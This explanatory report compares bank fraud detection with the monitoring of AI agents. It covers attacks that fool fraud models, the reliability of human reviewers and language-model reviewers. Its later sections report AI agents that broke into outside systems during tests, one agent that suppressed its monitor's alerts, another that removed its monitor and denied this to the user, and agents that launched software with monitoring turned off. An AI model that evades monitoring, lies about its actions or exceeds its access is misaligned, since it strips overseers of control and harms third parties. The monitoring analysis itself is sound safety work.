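A bank can protect against this by keeping a second limit in a separate system, so that an intruder has to break into both. It can also require a second person to approve any large increase in a limit, and regularly compare card balances with the money that customers or employers paid in. The invented balances would have failed that comparison. These protections cause delays and some false alarms. For example, a charity that needs to load thousands of cards after an earthquake would have to wait for the extra approval.

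### How researchers attack fraud models

Researchers have also tested whether attackers can fool a model by altering the details it receives. Their results depend heavily on what they assume the attacker knows.

*Foe for Fraud* (2025) gives the attacker full access to a logistic regression, a simple model that converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. The attack starts with frauds that the model correctly flags, then shifts their features slightly in the directions that make them look honest. Small shifts can add up. If a model has 30 features with an average weight of 0.5, and the attacker moves each by 0.1, the sum changes by

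30 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.5

which is enough to cut a score of 50% to about 18%. The researchers then tried the altered payments on a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to find out whether an attack on one model carries over to another.

Few criminals would have this much access without an insider or a break-in like those at the card processors. The second model is a more realistic target because the attacker can't see inside it, but the researchers trained it on the same data as the first. A thief with a stolen card also can't freely alter every feature. They can choose the shop and the amount but can't change the record of what the cardholder bought last month.

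The attacker in *Boundary on the Table* (2025) needs much less access and learns from the model's decisions. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model tested, including gradient boosting and recent neural networks. In earlier work, attacks on simpler models succeeded roughly 30% to 60% of the time.

However, the 95% figure comes from a dataset about credit card applications, and deciding whom to approve is a different problem from spotting a stolen card. A laboratory attacker can also keep trying with few consequences, whereas a thief may have the card blocked after a few refusals. Even so, banks often take days to block a card.

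*FRAUD-RLA* (2025) finds that most such attacks are poorly suited to card fraud. Many were designed for image recognition, where the attacker starts with a particular picture and changes it slightly. A card thief has no original payment to preserve and can choose any values within their control, which in some ways makes the task easier.

Another common method is to build a copy of the target model and practise on it. This usually requires labelled payments, which criminals would struggle to get. Fraud is so rare that even a stolen sample would contain very little of it.

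*FRAUD-RLA* instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. This approach is closer to what payment companies report. The New Statesman describes criminals using AI to test payment controls and adjust their tactics as defences respond. Visa says AI is making existing kinds of fraud faster, larger and more precise, but hasn't created entirely new ones. The laboratory success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often real attacks succeed, but they do suggest that a bank shouldn't rely on keeping its model secret.

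### Why disguised fraud can still look absurd

Disguises take effort, so criminals disguise what the system measures and have little reason to disguise anything else. A person who looks at something else may therefore notice the fraud at once, even when the criminals have worked hard to look normal.

Visa's 2025 report describes guessing attacks that spread their attempts across merchants around the world. Each merchant receives too few attempts to trigger its rate limits, but anyone who could see the attempts at all the merchants together would notice the attack. The micro-charges the FTC described worked in a similar way.

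Human reviewers don't have a general advantage, because criminals also disguise what people check. According to Visa, fake merchants often use AI to help produce their documents and websites, and they pass checks on both even though many have unusually high rates of declined payments. A reviewer reading the website would see a respectable consultancy, but a simple count of declined payments would look suspicious. If banks relied mainly on human reviewers, criminals would put more effort into fooling them.

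Fraudsters can disguise a payment most completely by persuading the real customer to make it. The card, device and location are then genuine, and the anomaly is a phone call or an online romance that the bank knows nothing about. A relative who overheard the call might stop the payment in seconds. Visa identified nearly $1 billion of attempted scam fraud in the second half of 2025 and more than $1.4 billion of potential fraud in the next six months. Paul Fabara, Visa's chief risk officer, wrote in the spring 2026 report that attackers often turn to targeting people when other defences get stronger. Some of the money no longer lost to guessed card numbers may therefore now be lost to scams.

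Imitation doesn't explain every absurd miss. Customer A made no visible attempt to disguise £26 million as normal activity in a personal account, and Nationwide's monitoring was weak enough for the money to arrive anyway. Imitation better explains misses at institutions with good systems, where the obvious routes no longer work.

### Defences and what they cost

Combining merchants' data is the best defense against attacks spread thinly across many merchants. If a group makes 10,000 trial payments at 5,000 merchants, each merchant receives two on average, while a card network sees every attempt on its own cards. Stripe's improved model similarly combines recent activity for the buyer, card, device and merchant.

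A network sees more than a single shop does, but its mistakes also do more harm, because misreading a pattern can turn away customers at thousands of shops. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes an extensive review of how blocking would affect honest payments before anything is blocked. This is sensible, though it may give an attack more time. In the second half of 2024, Visa blocked 134.3 million presumed fraudulent transactions in advance. American Banker reports that this was 76% of the incidents Visa detected, so Visa didn't stop every attack it detected.

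The companies that see the most transactions also don't necessarily pay for the fraud. "We don't bear the losses of the transaction," Fabara told American Banker when discussing scams. Visa still has a commercial reason to prevent fraud, because banks want a safe network, but that incentive is less direct than losing the money.

Limits on how fast a system accepts requests are simpler. Stripe credits its limits with blocking nearly 40 million card-testing payments in one year. Such limits work best against attackers in a hurry, because a patient attacker can slow down. A strict limit may also block honest customers when concert tickets go on sale.

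Banks can make their checks less predictable. With a fixed limit of £1,000, a payment of £999 always avoids the check. If the bank also checks a random 5% of payments slightly below the limit, someone who makes 20 of them has a 64% chance of facing at least one check. A bank with 20,000 such payments a day would make 1,000 extra checks daily, nearly all on honest customers. Some will reasonably ask why the bank delayed their payment and not an identical one. Management also has to explain its thresholds to examiners, so it would need to document the random element.

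Vaguer refusal messages also make probing harder. A message that identifies which detail is wrong helps an honest customer correct a typing mistake, but a criminal can also infer from it that other details may be right. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* reports that the company Verifi sells tools for adjusting these messages to combat card testing. But honest customers who see only "payment declined" may call the bank or give up. An approval is harder to hide, although a shop can hold back the goods while it checks.

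Card testing can harm a merchant even if every test is declined. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* warns that a large number of declines can damage a merchant's reputation with card issuers and networks, which makes all its payments look riskier. Honest customers may then have their payments declined too. It is therefore better to block the tests before they reach the issuer, if the merchant or processor can recognise them.

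The long delay between guessing a card's details and using them gives banks another chance to prevent fraud. A Visa service identifies cards exposed by testing so that issuers can protect them before thieves spend anything. Replacing all of them would inconvenience many people whose cards criminals would never have used. If thieves would otherwise take £158, the British average for a defrauded card, from one in 20 exposed cards, replacing each card prevents an expected loss of about £8. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a new card and on how many customers stop using their card when its number changes.

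## How reliable human reviewers are

Whether a person would have caught a missed fraud depends on what they are shown. Most people would probably notice an absurd case if they saw it alone. They are less reliable when the same case is one of dozens of alerts to review in an afternoon, and banks mostly use people to work through such queues. Nobody could find the case by reading all of a bank's payments.

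Reviewers who see only alerts also miss some of the frauds the system flags. At the hypothetical bank with 10 million payments a day, the strict threshold flags 55% of frauds. If reviewers recognise 80% of the frauds they see, the bank stops 44% of all frauds.

### The broken leg

The best argument for human judgement is that people use facts nobody thought to record and ask whether a story makes sense. For example, Fowler Oldfield's cash smelled musty, and the Nationwide auditors knew which accounts should receive wage subsidies.

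In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of when a person should overrule a formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are rare.

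A £26 million payment of wage subsidies into a nearly unused personal account is nearly conclusive evidence of fraud, because the amount is indisputable and there is hardly any innocent explanation for it. Most facts that a reviewer notices are weaker evidence. One UBS customer had moved to Russia for a university job, but he may have looked suspicious because he received $2 million from there and kept logging in from there.

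Meehl doubted that experts would judge well when to override a formula. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl discussed nearly 100 studies that compared experts with statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in almost all of them. When experts could override a formula, they found too many exceptions to it, and more of their changes were wrong than right. The three psychologists thought that experts who intervened less often might beat the formula, but said that researchers hadn't tested this properly.

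Reviewers can easily make a good formula's results worse by overriding it. If a formula is right in 90 of 100 cases and a reviewer changes ten answers at random, only about one change will be right. A reviewer four times as good at finding the formula's mistakes would still make four good changes and six bad ones, which cuts accuracy from 90% to 88%.

However, accuracy gives every mistake equal weight. At the earlier costs of £200 for a missed fraud and £10 for a false alarm, a reviewer who stops payments the model would have allowed needs to be right only about one time in 20, while one who clears payments the model would have stopped needs to be right more than 95% of the time. Banks should therefore make it easier for staff to raise an alarm than to dismiss one. A reviewer can also phone the customer and may learn a new fact, which is a good reason to trust the reviewer's decision after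 the call.

### Rare targets and a gorilla in a scan

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

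Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The baggage figure comes from undercover tests in which people tried to sneak weapons through, so rarity explains only part of it.

Boredom may explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which either 10% or 50% of the displays contained a target. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention.

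The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only one that improved detection gave people short bursts of frequent targets and told them how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. A bank could try something similar by planting old, confirmed frauds in the queue and telling reviewers when they miss one.

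If reading case files works like searching pictures, lowering an alert threshold could make reviewers less reliable because frauds would be rarer among the alerts. At the invented bank, frauds make up 21.6% of the strict threshold's queue and 3.8% of the loose one's. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the frauds in the strict queue but only 60% in the loose one. With the loose threshold, the bank would review eight times as many alerts but find 2,400 frauds a day instead of 2,475. The 90% and 60% are guesses, because no experiment has measured this effect for fraud alerts.

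People can also overlook something large and strange while they concentrate on something else. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for small lung nodules in CT scans. They had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty didn't notice it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. A review, *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, also notes that radiologists who find one abnormality in an image become less likely to notice others.

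Expertise may even make this worse. Robson and Tangen (2023, *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large one. They consider this a sign of skill, because experts have learned to filter out whatever doesn't help them match prints. A reviewer checking for structuring might similarly study the size of each deposit and never notice that the customer's home address contains the word "office".

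The gorilla study is weaker evidence that reviewers would miss an absurd amount, because the gorilla had nothing to do with the radiologists' task, whereas a fraud reviewer is supposed to look at the amount. A reviewer who opened Customer A's file after the £26 million arrived would very probably have noticed it.

### Professional fraud analysts

Two experiments measured how well professional fraud analysts do their job. Both used the same three analysts and real orders from a large online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approved orders with low scores and rejected those with high scores, and analysts reviewed most of the rest. Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the first experiment (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021). Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated it with more orders, a realistic share of fraud and the option to pass a case to a senior analyst (*On the Importance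 of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022).

| Experiment | What analysts saw | Fraud in sample | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues | Order details | 50% | 36% | 16% | 62% |
| Jesus and colleagues | Details and model score | 50% | 25% | 20% | 51% |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Order details | 15% | 49% | 19% | 77% |
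| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Details and model score | 15% | 49% | 12% | 82% |

The analysts missed at least half the fraud in every row. In the second experiment, approving every order would have been 85% accurate, better than the analysts, but would have caught no fraud.

The score made analysts less accurate in the first experiment and more accurate in the second, and it didn't raise recall in either. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic share of fraud in the first experiment may have misled the analysts. People who expect most orders to be legitimate could easily approve too many when half are fraudulent. In the second experiment, the score mainly reduced false alarms and decision time. The average decision took 51 seconds instead of 79, partly because analysts passed fewer cases to a senior colleague.

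Explanations of the score didn't improve analysts' decisions, though analysts took longer and generally felt more confident. The explanations came from three common methods that list the features with the most influence on a score. Analysts did about as well with sham explanations based on irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in an order's timestamp.

The experiments are better evidence about the ordinary queue, where even experienced professionals can't reliably tell fraud from an honest order, than about absurd payments. The model had already removed the orders it could classify easily, so the analysts mostly saw difficult ones and wouldn't necessarily miss half of all absurd payments. The sample was also only three people, and they always saw the order details alone before they worked with scores, so practice could have affected the comparison.

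### People combined with models

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The losses were in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as in approving or declining a payment.

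The outcome depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone when the people were better, but reduced it by 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, people were 81% accurate at identifying birds, an AI was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. At identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate but people managed only 55%, and together they reached 69%. The researchers suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine.

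A person may know better than a model when an unusual fact, such as a broken leg, changes what someone is likely to do, but the model usually does better on thousands of similar card payments. A bank could therefore do better by giving people separate work, such as phoning customers about huge payments, than by asking them to second-guess every score.

Results from more recent experiments are similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the smaller group of experiments that also tested AI alone, they scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, although the studies can't establish that it caused them.

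Feedback might help as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the papers behind the 2024 results and found that participants in most experiments got no feedback on whether they were right. When they got both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform either alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with performance losses. Fraud reviewers may never find out that they wrongly cleared a case, especially in money laundering.

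### Why a miss looks obvious afterwards

People who read about a missed fraud already know how it ended. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who learned the outcome rated it more likely than those who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. A reader who knows that Customer A was a fraudster will similarly struggle to judge how suspicious the account looked in July 2020.

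The case has also been selected from a huge number of payments. The invented bank has eight absurd misses a year if one missed fraud in 100,000 looks absurd. If honest payments looked absurd just as often, the bank would also handle about 36,500 absurd-looking honest payments a year, and the public would never hear about them.

Fraudulent payments probably look absurd more often than honest ones do. If they did so 100 times as often, about 5% of absurd payments would be fraudulent, which is roughly the point at which stopping a £200 payment becomes worthwhile. A sensible bank might then investigate absurd payments, but its reviewers would find an innocent explanation for about 19 out of 20. After a few months, they might not examine the fraudulent ones very carefully.

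A fairer test is to hide the missed fraud among honest cases that look equally strange and give them all to reviewers who don't know the outcome. If most reviewers pick out the fraud, it is fair to say that a person who was shown the file would have caught it. The bank can then put the same file into a normal day's queue to find out how much the workload matters. Nationwide's reviewer cleared the account even though the file mentioned the furlough payments and a suspected fraud network.

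Neither test measures whether anyone would have found the payment without an alert. The invented bank would need about 3,700 reviewers to spend even ten seconds on each of its 10 million daily payments. Only 0.05% of those payments would be fraudulent, far below the 1% rate at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of their targets. The auditors who found Customer A avoided this problem by sorting the accounts and reading only the top of the list.

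Selection bias matters much less for the most extreme payments. Few personal accounts receive £26 million, so few honest cases could be confused with the fraud. Nationwide's early decisions can look worse in hindsight than they were, but that hardly excuses its failure to check the last four payments.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a case file much as a person does, including the payment history and the customer's stated occupation. It isn't subject to afternoon fatigue, and it can use general knowledge that a fraud score lacks, such as the purpose of a wage subsidy. The results so far depend heavily on what other information the model is given.

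Language models are poor at detecting fraud when they are given only the current payment. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) found them substantially worse than good conventional models. Giving them similar past cases helped, but the size of the improvement varied widely between datasets.

The best evidence comes from *SR-Fraud*, a study by researchers at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They tested language models on 16,140 payments that earlier screening had allowed, 813 of which were fraudulent. The table compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a conventional gradient-boosting model.

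| Test | Claude's recall compared with the conventional model |
|---|---|
| All fraud, current payment only | 21.6 points lower |
| All fraud, with recent payment history | 5.0 points higher |
| A sudden burst of 206 small frauds, with history | 38.4 points higher |
| 55 high-value frauds, with history | 16.4 points lower |

Claude blocked 2% of payments without the history and 6% with it, while the conventional model blocked 5%. These rates account for part of the difference, but the history clearly mattered too. Among customers with at least three earlier payments, Claude blocked 4.5% of payments when it had the right history and 61% when the researchers substituted another customer's. It was evidently comparing each payment with what that customer normally did, which is close to checking whether the story behind the payment makes sense.

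Claude also recognised the burst of small frauds without having seen labelled examples, as one might hope a human reviewer would. Its weakness on high-value fraud is more worrying for cases like Customer A's. The researchers fixed this by adding rules based on past mistakes, after checking the rules against confirmed outcomes. The complete system caught more high-value fraud than the conventional model. However, its overall advantage over a regularly retrained conventional model was small enough to be due to chance when both had to block the same number of payments.

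Language models can also override a good score too often, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl said of experts. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, gave Llama 3.3, an older open model, 60 difficult synthetic cases, along with a conventional model's score and other evidence. Llama got 39 right, while following the score alone would have got 43 right. It departed from the score eight times, always to clear the payment, and was wrong six times. It wrote a coherent justification each time, so its explanations were no guide to whether it was right. It never passed a case to a person, though it had that option. The sample is too small to show that Llama was worse overall than the score alone.

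Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, studied a more routine job, in which bank staff clear the many false matches between customers' names and sanctions lists. Huyut created 12,200 artificial customers, 1,200 of them based on people on the lists. Ordinary name-matching software failed to raise an alert for 83 of the 1,200, mostly because of Turkish spellings such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Three language models then each wrongly cleared between 17 and 25 of the remaining 1,117, so most of the misses happened before any reviewer, human or machine, would have seen the case.

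The models greatly reduced work. One sent seven innocent customers for further investigation, while a simple date-of-birth rule sent 298. But once Huyut excluded 21 faulty test cases, the simple rule missed none of the listed people who had triggered an alert. One model sometimes cleared customers after writing that it should escalate them. Huyut concludes that a bank should use these models only after a fixed date check and should escalate every case where a name is in doubt.

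Language models do better when their designers control the evidence. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.41 for a language model alone and 0.51 to 0.56 for conventional models on synthetic money-laundering alerts. The language model reached 0.62 when it had to cite retrieved evidence and the researchers checked whether its answer changed sensibly after they altered a key fact.

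One bank's experience is encouraging but hard to interpret. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a month in which three analysts used a new system to find money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, and the share that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to over 89%, so the number of worthwhile alerts roughly doubled. A conventional model chose the alerts, and a language model only wrote summaries of them. The analysts said the summaries helped them decide quickly whether an alert was plausible. That may save time, but analysts in the earlier experiments also felt more confident with explanations that didn't improve their decisions.

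Few studies directly compare people with automated systems at detecting fraud. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) found that language models were better than a sample of 1,201 people at spotting investment fraud, but the task was to advise investors, not to review alerts. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) points to studies of AI investigators that don't report the AI's speed, cost per decision or performance against human analysts.

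In *AMLBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra investigated 24 real cases of cryptocurrency laundering and used an average of 1.73 million tokens per case. Tokens are the pieces of text that AI companies charge for, and at a hypothetical price of $5 per million, each case would cost about $9. Investigating all 12,745 of the strict threshold's daily alerts this thoroughly would cost about $110,000 a day. The real cost would probably be lower, because most alerts should need far less work than a major cryptocurrency theft.

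Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 are well behind the best models of late 2026, but stronger models may not solve these problems automatically. The Coinbase researchers found that newer versions of Claude and GPT did worse on their test than older ones. Fraud review depends on a company's own data and its definition of fraud, which a generally more capable model doesn't necessarily have.

A language model placed at the end of an alert queue, like a human reviewer, never sees the frauds that raised no alert. But a model could instead read every payment, which people could not. Claude took about 1.4 seconds per payment with the history included, so roughly 170 copies running around the clock could read all of the invented bank's 10 million daily payments.

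False alarms would then become the main problem. Claude blocked about 964 payments in the Coinbase test, which contained only 813 frauds, so it must have blocked at least 151, or 1%, of the honest payments. At that rate, the invented bank would get about 100,000 false alarms a day, as many as with its loose threshold.

A bank could instead use the model on accounts that have some history and whose activity has suddenly changed, since Claude's advantage came from account history. If 100,000 payments a day fit that description, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them would take 22 reviewers.

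## What carries over to monitoring AI agents

AI companies have a problem much like a bank's. Their staff give tasks to AI agents, and each task produces a trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw, reasoned and did. There are far too many trajectories for people to read, and a few contain something the company would want to stop. So the companies use AI models to read them and send a small share to people.

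Most of the lessons from fraud detection carry over, and the one about coverage carries over almost unchanged. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and most of these agents seem to have been running unmonitored. The biggest difference is that a monitor can read an agent's reasoning, which is helpful in some cases and misleading in others.

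### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

The best-documented monitoring system in everyday use checks the coding agents that OpenAI's staff work with. These agents can access some of the company's internal systems, including the code behind its safeguards. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how the system worked in March.

When a session ends, a monitor reads all of it, including the instructions, the agent's reasoning, the commands it ran and the results. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules. Within 30 minutes it assigns a category and severity and alerts a team to suspicious cases. People read only those cases, which gives staff some privacy.

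In five months the system read tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations produced alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff had provoked bad behaviour as a test. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

In one case, an agent got an "access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before it complied. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such cases rarer but didn't end them. Banks don't have this option because they don't control the instructions a thief follows.

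OpenAI has since rebuilt much of the system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. If the investigators find that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages three teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

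That last rule reverses what happened at several of the banks, where an alert that nobody had time to investigate simply lapsed.

### Runs that no monitor was checking

In March, less than 0.1% of the coding traffic went unmonitored, mostly from bespoke or local setups. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, this is up to 30,000 trajectories. They aren't a random sample, because an engineer may build a bespoke setup to give an agent unusual freedom. But the monitor found only about one moderate case per 30,000 trajectories, so the unmonitored agents would have had to misbehave about 1,000 times as often to produce as many cases as the monitor found.

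That percentage covered only coding agents in internal use, and a more important gap lay outside it. OpenAI disclosed in August that it hadn't monitored every training run and test in which a model could use tools. Similarly, a bank could truthfully say that it screened 99.9% of its CHAPS payments while screening none of its BACS payments. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. For Astra, its most capable model at the time, it requires monitoring whenever the model is used with tools.

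Anthropic had a similar gap. Four of its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests in 2026. Each model was asked to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access on.

According to Anthropic, in the most serious case Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an account. Anyone reading the transcript would have wondered why a sealed exercise required this, but nobody was reading it. Anthropic already monitored its internal coding agents, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says this monitoring missed tests, especially those run by outside firms. For most tests, the company had only run automated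 reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

OpenAI also monitors agents that its customers build, but the coverage depends on how a customer's software connects to the model. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers, warns that the system can miss problems. Of the two interfaces it lists, Chat Completions has no such monitoring, although other safety checks apply. Some requests through the other, Responses, can trigger alerts but not an automatic stop. A customer could therefore lose this monitoring by switching from Responses to Chat Completions, even if the agent does the same work. The page states this gap openly, which TD Bank's executives did not do about Zelle.

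### Who noticed the break-ins, and when

| Break-in | When it happened | When the company noticed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | Staff were gathering old transcripts |
| Three other Claude models do the same | April onwards | July | A search of old transcripts |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Mid-August | A review of old activity |
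| OpenAI agents attack the AI platform Hugging Face | July | Reportedly about a week later | Unclear |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs began on 23 July and identified three incidents the next day. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. The evidence had gone unnoticed for up to three months but took about a day to find once somebody searched for it, much as Nationwide's auditors found Customer A by sorting a list.

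The search also missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the fourth incident in them while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the break-ins.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had not detected anything. The repository's security system removed the malicious package within about an hour, but Anthropic still learned of the incident from its own review.

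Detection accounted for only part of the delay in the Medicare portal case. The agent reached public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The company took about eight weeks to discover the access and nearly four more to tell the government agency concerned.

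According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, OpenAI sent its warning on 10 September to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency read it the next day, told Australia's cyber-intelligence service four days later and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

OpenAI took four weeks to warn the victim, which had a security hole to close. That delay was almost normal by the 30-day standard for US banks' suspicious activity reports, but those reports go to the authorities and are usually about money that has already moved. OpenAI has accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

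In the Hugging Face case, someone other than OpenAI seems to have noticed the attack first. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation saying OpenAI noticed only well after the attack had ended and the FBI knew about it.

People can also notice a problem and not tell anyone outside the organization. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks, but OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Like Nationwide's handling of the account after its auditors' warning, this was a failure to act on a problem people had already found.

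### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Two cases in October went wrong differently, because the agents were being monitored and interfered with the monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the first to 3 October and the discovery of the second to 6 October. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) gives the details.

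In the first case, a researcher told an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post anything on Slack while it searched for feedback there. When the monitor for the job stalled, the agent at first decided that the instruction didn't apply to safety alerts, and a second agent working under it agreed. The first agent then reversed that decision and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them.

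In the second case, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra removed the monitor while copying a design from another project. The user asked directly whether it had done so, and the agent said no.

Neither case got OpenAI's top severity rating, the only one that immediately pages the security team, and no system stopped either run. This repeats the lesson about thresholds and makes the March figures less reassuring. OpenAI may have changed its severity scale since then, but if an agent can remove its monitor and deny doing so without getting the top rating, five months without a top-level alert could still have included fairly serious misbehaviour.

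OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent, while still monitored itself, launched new software with monitoring switched off. Bank customers can rarely create such a gap in monitoring. The nearest equivalent is the cash-machine thefts, in which hackers changed the withdrawal limits that were supposed to stop them.

The remedy banks use for lost data should work here too. A separate system that agents can't alter could compare the number of jobs launched each day with the number monitored, and the findings a monitor records with the alerts people receive. OpenAI plans the stricter step of requiring a documented safety argument for monitoring each type of job and automatically ending jobs that fall short.

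OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for what the agents did. They may have followed routine instructions too zealously, or they may have a tendency to avoid monitoring specifically, and the company is designing tests to tell the two apart. The alerts stop in either case, so the cause makes little difference to coverage, but it matters a great deal for what the agents might do next.

### Labels without chargebacks

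OpenAI's March monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and others they hadn't. Employees can report only what they notice, so this doesn't show that the monitor has excellent recall.

Suppose agents misbehave 200 times. In 100 cases they do something visible, such as deleting a colleague's file, and in the other 100 they quietly read passwords they don't need. Employees report 30 of the visible cases. A monitor that catches all the visible cases and none of the quiet ones will flag everything employees reported, plus 70 cases they didn't, but its actual recall is 50%.

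OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses on real traffic. A cardholder may eventually spot a strange charge on a statement, but an agent's user may never see what the agent did, and a false denial like the one in October could keep the user from reporting it. People could read a random sample of unflagged trajectories, but as with payments, finding no problems in 3,000 of them would still be consistent with a miss rate of 0.1%.

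AI companies have a source of labels that would be useful to banks. They can ask an agent to misbehave and check whether the monitor catches it. OpenAI's monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, though the company says the test was in several respects easier than real use.

Companies can also replay an incident involving an AI agent, which Nationwide could not do with Customer A. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the break-ins, changed one piece of evidence and tested whether the models still attacked. But a company can replay only the incidents it has found, so a monitor that does well on them may still miss other kinds.

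### Rare events and cheap readers

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million transcripts. Fraudulent bank transfers in Europe are more than 1,000 times as common. A detector that caught all seven runs and wrongly flagged one transcript in a million would raise about 481 false alarms, so its precision would be 1.4%.

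Anthropic made this manageable by searching in two steps. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes per transcript, about 900 people would have needed a year to do the same work. Cheap machine review therefore eases one of the tightest constraints on fraud teams, though someone still has to deal with whatever it flags. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the company didn't say how much of its total computing this covers.

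A simpler signal could have revealed the break-ins much earlier. All seven runs took place in tests that were supposed to have no internet access, so any outside connection was an anomaly. Counting such connections requires no judgement about the agent's intent. Anthropic accepts that it and its testing partner could have examined the network logs more thoroughly.

OpenAI's March figures suggest a very strict threshold. If the monitor read 30 million trajectories, it raised a moderate alert on about 0.003% of them. The invented bank's strict threshold flagged 0.1% of honest payments, about 30 times that rate. The published numbers could mean that agents behave well nearly all the time or that the threshold hides a lot of misbehavior.

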